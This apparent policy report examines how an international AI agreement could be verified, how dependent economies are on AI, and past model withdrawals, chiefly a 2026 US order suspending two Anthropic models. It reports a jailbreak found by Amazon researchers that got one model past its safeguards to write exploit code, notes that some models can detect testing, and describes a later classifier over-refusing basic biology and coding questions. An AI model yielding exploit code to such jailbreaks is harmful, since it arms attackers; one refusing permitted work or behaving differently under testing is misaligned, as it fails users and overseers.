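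Satellites would therefore probably notice a site that could train another Astra, but they might miss one that could train another Kimi K2.5, which needed only about 1,800 H100s. Algorithmic progress also keeps shrinking the site that inspectors need to find. Even at the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a run on Astra's scale would shrink to the satellite limit in just over two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared sites will be the first task in a chip agreement to become unmanageable. If governments also controlled the chip factories, they would at least have to do this search only once, since no new chips could reach undeclared sites.

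### What are the chips doing?

Suppose China has declared a data centre and American inspectors have counted the chips. If the deal requires the site to close, the inspectors only have to confirm that the power stays off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the dependable last resort. But most owners will want to keep running permitted models, and then the inspectors need to know what the chips are computing.

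Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is especially promising. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, while chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data freely but give the group a slow link to everything outside it, fast enough to send answers but far too slow for training across many groups. The inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code, so they would learn few secrets.

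This limit works better against very large runs than against the draft agreement's cap. If an H100 runs at about 40% of its theoretical speed, 128 of them would still reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven months. The limit would also weaken if researchers learned to train well with less communication between chips.

Inspectors could instead audit the work. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a proposal by Naci Cankaya for rivals who don't trust each other's electronics. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable leaving the data centre, so both countries get a copy of every answer. The inspecting country's computer, which stays in the building, turns each answer into a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the content, and sends only the hashes home. The inspecting country then picks some answers at random. In a sealed room at the data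 centre, computers from both sides run the original questions through the model again, and only a verdict leaves the room, on whether the answers match and whether the treaty allows them.

Inspectors need few audits, and the number doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the answers break the rules, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 1% and n = 300. So after 300 clean audits, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers break the rules, and after 10,000, that fewer than 0.03% do.

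The size of the data centre does matter for training. Cankaya designed the scheme for inference, and according to the post, training would be harder because auditors might have to rerun the entire data centre's work from the last saved version of the model. Inspectors would also need to do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours that the declared work required and checking that too few are left for a prohibited run. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy a site with 1,000 H100s for about a month, which inspectors could easily notice. With 100,000 H100s, it would take about seven hours, or less than 0.1% of a year, so enforcing such a low cap would require almost perfect accounts from the largest data centres.

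Researchers disagree about how soon inspectors could verify how AI chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that showing known chips are not training a large model "appears difficult" and that most methods needed years of development, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking AI work in data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending inspectors into AI companies now to question employees, examine the hardware and direct AI agents to search company records.

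Much of this disagreement is about inspectors' access. An inspector with full access to OpenAI's offices could probably spot a large unapproved training run, but would also learn a lot about how to build a frontier model. AI Frontiers' plan therefore seems better suited to a government checking its own companies than to China checking American ones. Chips that cannot train models, as in the hardwired pause, would make verification much simpler, but the millions of chips already installed can train them.

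### Has restricted research stopped?

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, so the draft agreement also bans research that would advance general-purpose models or weaken the checks. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but is unsure how well they would work together.

Inspectors could not reliably find small experiments. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale.

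People may be easier to watch than small clusters. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, and that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work permanently inside known AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

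Inspectors could find some evidence of forbidden research in the models and their training code. If they review the code for every large training run that the treaty permits, an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody has been doing it. A model that performs better than its known training inputs can explain would be weaker evidence, because developers can't predict abilities precisely and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

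Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, progress would only slow, and inspectors would have trouble measuring the remaining research. His best detection methods also depend on people who might reveal secret work. Once AI systems can do the research on their own, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. AI systems are much harder to find than scientists, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression.

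### Are the weights gone?

A developer that has agreed to delete a model can invite inspectors to check the file's fingerprint, confirm that it is the right model, and watch the disk being destroyed. The inspectors would then know that this copy is gone, but not whether others exist, because copying a file does not change the original.

Inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium because uranium can only be in one place at a time. They could not account for model weights in the same way, since the weights from a single training run can be copied onto any number of disks.

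Even the developer may not know whether every copy of a model is gone. Barnett points out that training scatters copies over many machines, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. So a company might honestly delete every copy it had and still be wrong to say that the model was gone. Better inspections of the company would not solve this, because someone else may have a copy. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories, and none of the categories covers the deletion of weights.

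Inspectors would have a better chance of verifying a deletion if they were there from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would monitor closely. They propose this to keep track of every running copy, but it would also make a later deletion much more convincing. The proposal can't help with models that companies trained and copied before inspectors arrived.

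For those models, governments could try to check use instead of possession. Running a withdrawn model for millions of customers would take thousands of chips in data centres that inspectors could visit. Scher considers letting monitored chips run only approved models, but notes that the closest precedent, the software locks publishers put on films and music, has a poor record.

None of this would cover a model running on a single server. An eight-chip server can run a leading open-weight model but falls below the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so nobody would have to declare it. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight, but they expect even clusters of 16 to be hard to find.

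## Substitutes and economic dependence

Inspectors have less to do when people are willing to give up a technology. Once cars ran well on unleaded petrol, few motorists had a reason to hoard leaded petrol. People who hold a strong AI model will want to keep it unless they have a good substitute or can easily do without it.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on the job. Even CFCs needed a different replacement for each use. Spray-can makers changed the propellant, while some electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water. But engineers always knew what a coolant or a cleaning fluid had to do. The same AI model can write software, answer a bank's customers and keep a lonely person company, and a replacement for one of these jobs may be useless for the others.

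### Substitutes for each use

For nearly every use of AI, the possible substitutes are older or narrower AI models, conventional software and people. Search is the easiest use to replace because ordinary search engines still work. Someone who lost an AI assistant would go back to reading several web pages instead of one summary.

Programmers wrote software without AI until a few years ago and could do so again, more slowly. An older model could also do much of the work. Going back would be hardest for code that an AI system wrote and nobody on the staff has read closely, because programmers would have to work out what it does before they could safely change it. This gets harder each year as AI-written code accumulates.

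Companies used people and recorded menus to deal with customers before they had chatbots, and many still rely mostly on those methods. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Mint, describes how its writer still ends up angrily demanding a human when a bank transfer goes wrong.

Research is different. The same article mentions that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming to answer 377 open questions in mathematics. If the claims are correct, the model that wrote them answered questions that no mathematician or older model had, so nothing could currently replace it. Yet withdrawing it would disrupt little at first, since the manuscripts would remain and hardly anyone's daily work depends on new proofs. In some sciences a narrower model is enough. Biologists can predict protein shapes with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can't write a computer virus or hold a conversation.

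Staff officers planned military campaigns long before AI, but whether they can adequately replace it depends on how fast the enemy plans. A plan that takes two days to make is good enough if the enemy also needs two days, but may be worthless if the enemy needs ten minutes. An army could accept human planners or an older model if its rivals did the same and it could check that they had.

Another chatbot may not be a substitute for a user's companion chatbot, even if it converses just as well, because the user is attached to the one they know. Friends would be better for many people, but some turned to a chatbot because they had too few friends.

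People are the fallback in most of these jobs, and many are available for now. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 26% of small businesses had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff. Skipped hires gradually reduce the number of people who can do the work, because someone who is never hired never learns the job. The Carnegie Endowment describes some researchers who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade and others who expect gradual change over several decades. If the first group is right, a company that gave up AI in the late 2030s might struggle to find people who still knew the work.

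### Can older models replace stronger ones?

If governments withdrew the strongest models and let everybody keep using models from a year earlier, most businesses would probably notice little. According to *Data-centre slowdown*, mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly, and only a few can make full use of the best models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June 2026 note by the bank UBS, which found that 60% of the companies surveyed were limiting AI spending and moving work to open or Chinese models. A company that moves work to a cheaper model to save money evidently thinks that model is good enough for that work, but it may not be good enough for the jobs the company keeps on the expensive model.

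Moving between models is also routine. *Beyond Training* describes how OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to switch, and how Amazon's cloud service helps its customers migrate. Customers usually move to a newer version. A customer returning to an older model would have to retest it on everything they had built since, but would not have to start again.

An older model is a poor substitute for a newer one wherever people use AI against each other. A hospital's security staff could not rely on last year's model if attackers had this year's, and a trading firm would lose money to rivals with a faster or cleverer system. An older model is enough in these cases only if both sides go back to it, because the outcome depends on the gap between them.

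How much this helps depends on the rollback target:

- **One hosted model:** It helps a lot, because customers can return to the previous version or go to a competitor.
- **A published model:** It helps with users who don't need the dangerous ability, but not with those who want it.
- **One kind of use:** It rarely helps. If the use is designing pathogens, nobody should want an older model that also does it. A biologist who designs harmless proteins might need a narrow tool instead.
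- **Training capacity:** It helps most here, since users keep every tool they have.
- **Installed chips:** It doesn't help, because older models need chips too.

Supporters of a training halt rely heavily on the fourth case. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that states could keep the economic benefits of existing models without the disruption that stronger ones might bring. David Krueger, a co-author of the same plan for inference-only chips, writes in Fortune that it would not mean "tanking the U.S. economy" (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026). Barnett adds that continued use of existing models reduces the material and political burden of restraint, whereas powering chips off would greatly increase it.

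An older model could be an adequate substitute for users, but not for investors or the American economy. Investors have already paid for stronger models that don't exist yet, and American growth now relies partly on building the data centres that would train and run them.

### Use, spending and dependence

Economic dependence is the loss that remains after people have adjusted to a technology's withdrawal, and it can be very different from how much they use the technology. A family that streams a film every evening could go back to television and books without much harm, while a hospital that runs its emergency generator for three hours a year would be in serious trouble without it.

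Nobody has measured this loss for AI as a whole, so people quote figures for use, revenue and spending instead. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Adoption had looked flat in the Census results released in November 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used those results to estimate the share at 11%, but it weighted the share by employment, so its estimate is not directly comparable with the Minneapolis Fed's figures. OpenAI said in February that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week.

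Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in revenue in the nine months to September 2026, about $17 billion of it in the last three, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* (2026).

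| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Census: 22% of US firms | Whether a firm has used AI recently | How much it uses AI, and for what |
| ChatGPT: over 900 million weekly users | People who use it at least once in a week | Whether they would miss it or switch to a rival |
| Anthropic: $33.24 billion in nine months | What its customers pay | What AI is worth to them beyond the price, and whether they could buy it elsewhere |
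| OpenAI: about $70 billion a year | Current sales, projected over a year | The same, and whether sales will last |
| Four companies: over $700 billion in 2026 | Money going into buildings and equipment | Whether anyone will need what they build |

Survey results also depend heavily on wording. Researchers for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) surveyed about 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firms used some form of AI. That included older kinds of machine learning, which have little to do with chatbots. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a higher share among firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, but only 15% of these firms had fully built AI into their core work. Those firms would lose far more from a rollback than the rest.

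Anthropic's big customers look similar. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each paid it at least $100,000 over a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). That minimum is a small expense for a company with billions in sales.

Only one of these surveys included a direct question about losing AI. In a US Chamber of Commerce poll, 78% of small businesses that use AI said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits (Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026)). These answers show that owners expect some harm, but the poll did not measure how much would remain after a year. The Chamber lobbies for business, and owners answering such a question have an incentive to sound worried.

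### Has AI made firms more productive?

Withdrawing AI can only take away benefits that firms get from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. In the NBER survey, 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the following three years, though 60% expected no change. They answered before most of the models now on sale existed, so their answers probably understate what firms would lose from a withdrawal today.

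Small firms that use AI a lot report much bigger gains. In the PYMNTS survey, frequent users estimated that AI saved them outside help worth 16% of revenue. They also estimated losing 7% of revenue because their customers now used AI instead of hiring them. If AI were withdrawn, they would regain some of that business, so their net loss would be nearer 9% of revenue than 16%. These figures are the owners' guesses, and 27% of the businesses saw no financial effect.

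Controlled studies come closer to measuring dependence because they compare similar people with and without AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant. Agents who had it solved 15% more problems an hour on average. New agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. During outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived, which suggests that they had learned from it and that workers who lose such a tool may keep part of the benefit.

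METR, a research group that tests AI models, got the opposite result with programmers. Its 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers real tasks in code they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret. Their reluctance also shows how quickly people come to dislike working without a tool, whether or not it makes them faster.

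These experiments are a limited guide to a rollback because the people in them knew how to do the work without AI, and their employers had not yet reorganised around it. A company that has closed a department will find it harder to go back to working without AI.

### What CFCs were worth

DuPont's 1975 figure of more than $8 billion a year for industries tied to CFCs was about 0.5% of US GDP that year. AI already looks larger relative to the economy by one measure. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* reports that capital spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020. The comparable rise during the 1990s internet boom was about 1.5%.

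Neither number measures dependence. DuPont counted the whole output of the industries that used CFCs, as if those industries would have produced nothing without them. Fridge makers went on selling fridges after the switch away from CFCs, so DuPont's figure shows how far such estimates can overshoot. AI investment is money that companies spend to supply AI in the future, and it is a poor measure of what customers would lose today.

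The price of the substitute explains much of this. The chemicals that replaced CFCs cost five to ten times as much, but buyers hardly noticed because coolant is a small part of the price of a fridge. Where people are the substitute for AI, their pay may be most of the cost of the product or service.

### A customer-service department without its AI

A hypothetical company gets 600,000 customer questions a month. A human agent settles 300 of them a month unaided, or 345 with an AI assistant if the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured applies here. The company's chatbot settles 40% of the questions by itself, and would settle 30% with the previous generation of its model. An agent costs $4,000 a month, and the company pays its AI supplier $1 for each question the chatbot settles. All these numbers except the 15% are invented, but they are easy to change.

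| | Current model | Previous generation | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the chatbot settles | 240,000 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Questions left for agents | 360,000 | 420,000 | 600,000 |
| Agents needed | About 1,040 | About 1,220 | 2,000 |
| Monthly cost | $4.4 million | $5.1 million | $8.0 million |

Going back one generation raises the monthly cost by about 15%. At first the company is about 180 agents short, and roughly one question in ten goes unanswered. Overtime and some quick hiring could close most of that gap.

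Giving up AI raises the monthly cost by about 80%. On the first day, the company's 1,040 agents can handle only about half of the questions. It has to hire and train 960 more people, which might take a year, and customers wait on the phone until then. The backlog lasts only while the company adjusts. Its economic dependence on AI is the extra $3.6 million a month it keeps paying afterwards.

The result depends heavily on how much the chatbot improved between generations. If the previous chatbot had resolved only 10% of the questions, going back to it would cost about $1.9 million a month, more than half the loss from having no AI at all. Older models are therefore the best substitute when progress has been steady, but a worse one soon after a big jump in ability.

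The effect on a company also depends on whether its competitors lose the AI. If this company alone had to give it up, competitors with cheaper service could take its customers. If the whole industry gave it up, prices would rise and customers would pay much of the difference. Some customers might even be pleased, since 23% of small businesses in the PYMNTS survey said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. A company would therefore have reason to oppose losing its own model but tolerate a rule that applied to everyone.

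Most of the extra $3.6 million would go to the 960 new agents as wages. For the economy as a whole, the loss is the other work those people would have done. If they would otherwise have been unemployed, that loss is small, at least in the short run.

### Who would bear the loss

Investors would lose the most money if work on stronger models were halted. Anthropic alone has agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, and would still have to pay or renegotiate if its next model were forbidden. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a LessWrong post by an investor, tries to estimate the wider damage if an international agency severely limited AI development for two years from 2028.

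| Part of the stock market | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole market | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The pattern in the model's results is more believable than the numbers. In the model, companies outside AI nearly recover within a year because they lose little that they use, while AI developers lose the profits that investors had expected. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a one-year pause lowering the market by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%, because most of the damage comes from lower expectations of growth after the pause ends.

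But in the model, AI revenue without a pause would reach about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world economy produces in a year today. If AI is expected to earn less than that, halting it should cause a smaller crash. One commenter also objected that the post confuses the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI shares can go into other businesses.

Economists disagree widely about how much future growth there is to lose. In an NBER working paper, Wachter cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. Wachter also calculates that if companies expect at least to break even on the last data centre they build, they must be counting on productivity rising to roughly 2.7 times its present level. If Acemoglu is nearer the truth, investors will lose much of the money they have put into AI, with or without a pause.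 Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in the autumn of 2026, after it disclosed some financial details, although nobody had withdrawn a model.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) points out that such losses would affect ordinary people as well as banks and venture capitalists, because many Americans own shares. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, argues that opaque borrowing could make an AI crash resemble 2008 more than the dot-com crash. In that case, people who had never used a chatbot could lose their jobs.

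Governments have come to rely on the boom as well. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of AI construction and software (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The first estimate was 3.4%. In that estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Business investment is roughly a seventh of the economy, so it would account for about 1.8 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth.

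AI's share is smaller than that, because not all business investment is for AI and because the United States imports many of the chips. Buying an imported chip raises investment but adds the same amount to imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. AI also adds to growth indirectly. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households are spending their gains from AI shares. Nobody has a precise figure for AI's total contribution, but it is fairly clear that growth increasingly depends on it. The chief US economist at Oxford Economics expects growth to be "increasingly reliant on a capex boom", driven partly by AI, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026).

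A halt to data centre construction would free workers who could build houses instead. In the same quarter, home building fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres crowded it out, and The National Memo describes businesses that can't find construction workers. Investment would fall within a quarter or two, but the new houses would appear perhaps a year or two later, and the government might lose an election before then.

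## What happened when deployed AI models were withdrawn

Estimates of what people would lose without AI are mostly guesses, but on at least three occasions people have lost access to a model they were using. Anthropic switched off two models after a government order in June 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 because it had a newer model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks.

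### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, but added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

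The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models or any transfer to a foreigner in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use them.

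The order let Americans keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows roughly where a computer is, not its user's nationality. So Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The message said to use Opus 4.8, a less powerful model that Anthropic kept selling along with its others.

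Anthropic could act this quickly because it alone controlled the service, but it had not wanted to. Officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Users still had access that evening, and the company complied only after it received the letter threatening legal penalties.

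### Was the model dangerous?

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials about this on the Thursday evening, and at least five other companies raised concerns, according to Axios.

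Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If these tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did nothing to stop people from doing what Amazon had done. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought it described ordinary defensive work, though Anthropic had shown it to her.

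The government's side is harder to judge because it published so little. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a similar threat because none exceeded the level of Mythos. This seems to be the best argument for the order. It would mean that officials were worried less about what Amazon's jailbreak had produced than about what a better one might produce.

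The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the export rules do not cover remote access, which is how customers use AI models. An analysis published by Harvard Law Review also notes that the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority and his evidence, and whether open-weight models with the same ability were still in public use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of the export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order while it negotiated, so the case doesn't show whether a developer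 that went to court could have kept its model running.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

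The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The withdrawal lasted 18 days counting to the end of the controls, or 19 counting to the return of access. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer.

Lutnick attached conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring back the controls if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

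Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier stops more harmless coding requests than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. These filters remained after the order ended, so the episode's most lasting effect was to limit what customers could do with a model that was still on sale.

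### Where Anthropic's customers went

Developers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, which The Next Web called a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. The table shows the post's figures for text sent to the models, measured in tokens.

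| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | About 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15, release and withdrawal | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% from the second week to the fourth and was still higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out, which weakens the post's conclusion that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers. Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would have attracted developers anyway. The post's zeros for Z.ai are also slightly off, since its own daily figures for an older GLM model imply a share of 1 or 2%.

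OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most businesses. Chen and Soni of Reuters quote an industry specialist who says a company typically needs several months to move its AI systems to another model. They also quote an analyst who expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 without abandoning OpenAI or Anthropic. The outage lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show what large companies would have done.

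For most work, the withdrawal moved people back by one model and removed no general capability. Hacking may be an exception. If the government was right that nothing else matched Mythos, nobody outside Anthropic could use the best hacking model to attack or defend networks for two weeks. Anthropic still had the weights, and the order did not stop its American staff from using the model.

### Who paid and who complained

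The withdrawal did little damage to most companies, mainly because it came after only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that few of them had built the models into their products by then, and that a later suspension might do more damage. The case therefore provides little evidence about the effects of withdrawing a model that companies have relied on for a year.

Security professionals complained most. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had more than 40 signatures two days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, and that other leading models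 also had the flaw Amazon had reported. Chinese developers and state hackers were also unlikely to give up similar tools. Defenders therefore had more to lose than an ordinary software company.

When a government uses its control over a hosted model, it gives everyone else a reason to escape that control. Politicians in Europe were less interested in getting Fable 5 back than in never depending on an American company again. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, found that analysts expected governments and companies to look at French, Canadian and Chinese models instead. If they do, control over AI models will be spread more widely, and a single order from Washington will achieve less next time.

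### GPT-4o: protest, return and retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model it had released in May 2024, without being ordered to. On 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within days. He later said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o.

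On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Thousands of people signed petitions against the removal, but OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The share was small partly because OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o for users on the free plan.

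GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o on most capability tests, so users could still get help writing code or summarising documents. People objected to losing GPT-4o because they were attached to its manner, and benchmark scores would not have predicted that.

By February most users had already switched from GPT-4o to newer models on their own. The six months in between worked like a phaseout, which gave users time to get used to the newer models and left fewer people to protest. OpenAI could also ignore those who did, since it was keeping nearly all its customers. Even this retirement was only partial at first, because developers who paid for direct access could still use GPT-4o when ChatGPT's users lost it.

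### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more about its use of data, given Europeans a form to object to that use and added an age check for Italian users.

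The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly records of what more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries did on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They then compared the change in the Italians' output after the block with the change in the others' output over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as a general slowdown in the industry.

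The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. To find out why, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had matched it before the block. After the block, Italians showed much more interest in tools for getting round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways to bypass the block, and that looking for them took up working time.

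The recovery may have happened because programmers learned to manage without ChatGPT, which would mean they depended on it very little. They may instead have regained access through a foreign connection, in which case the recovery shows nothing about working without AI. The rise in the use of bypass tools supports the second explanation but does not show how many programmers in the sample used them. Programmers in Italy could also still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

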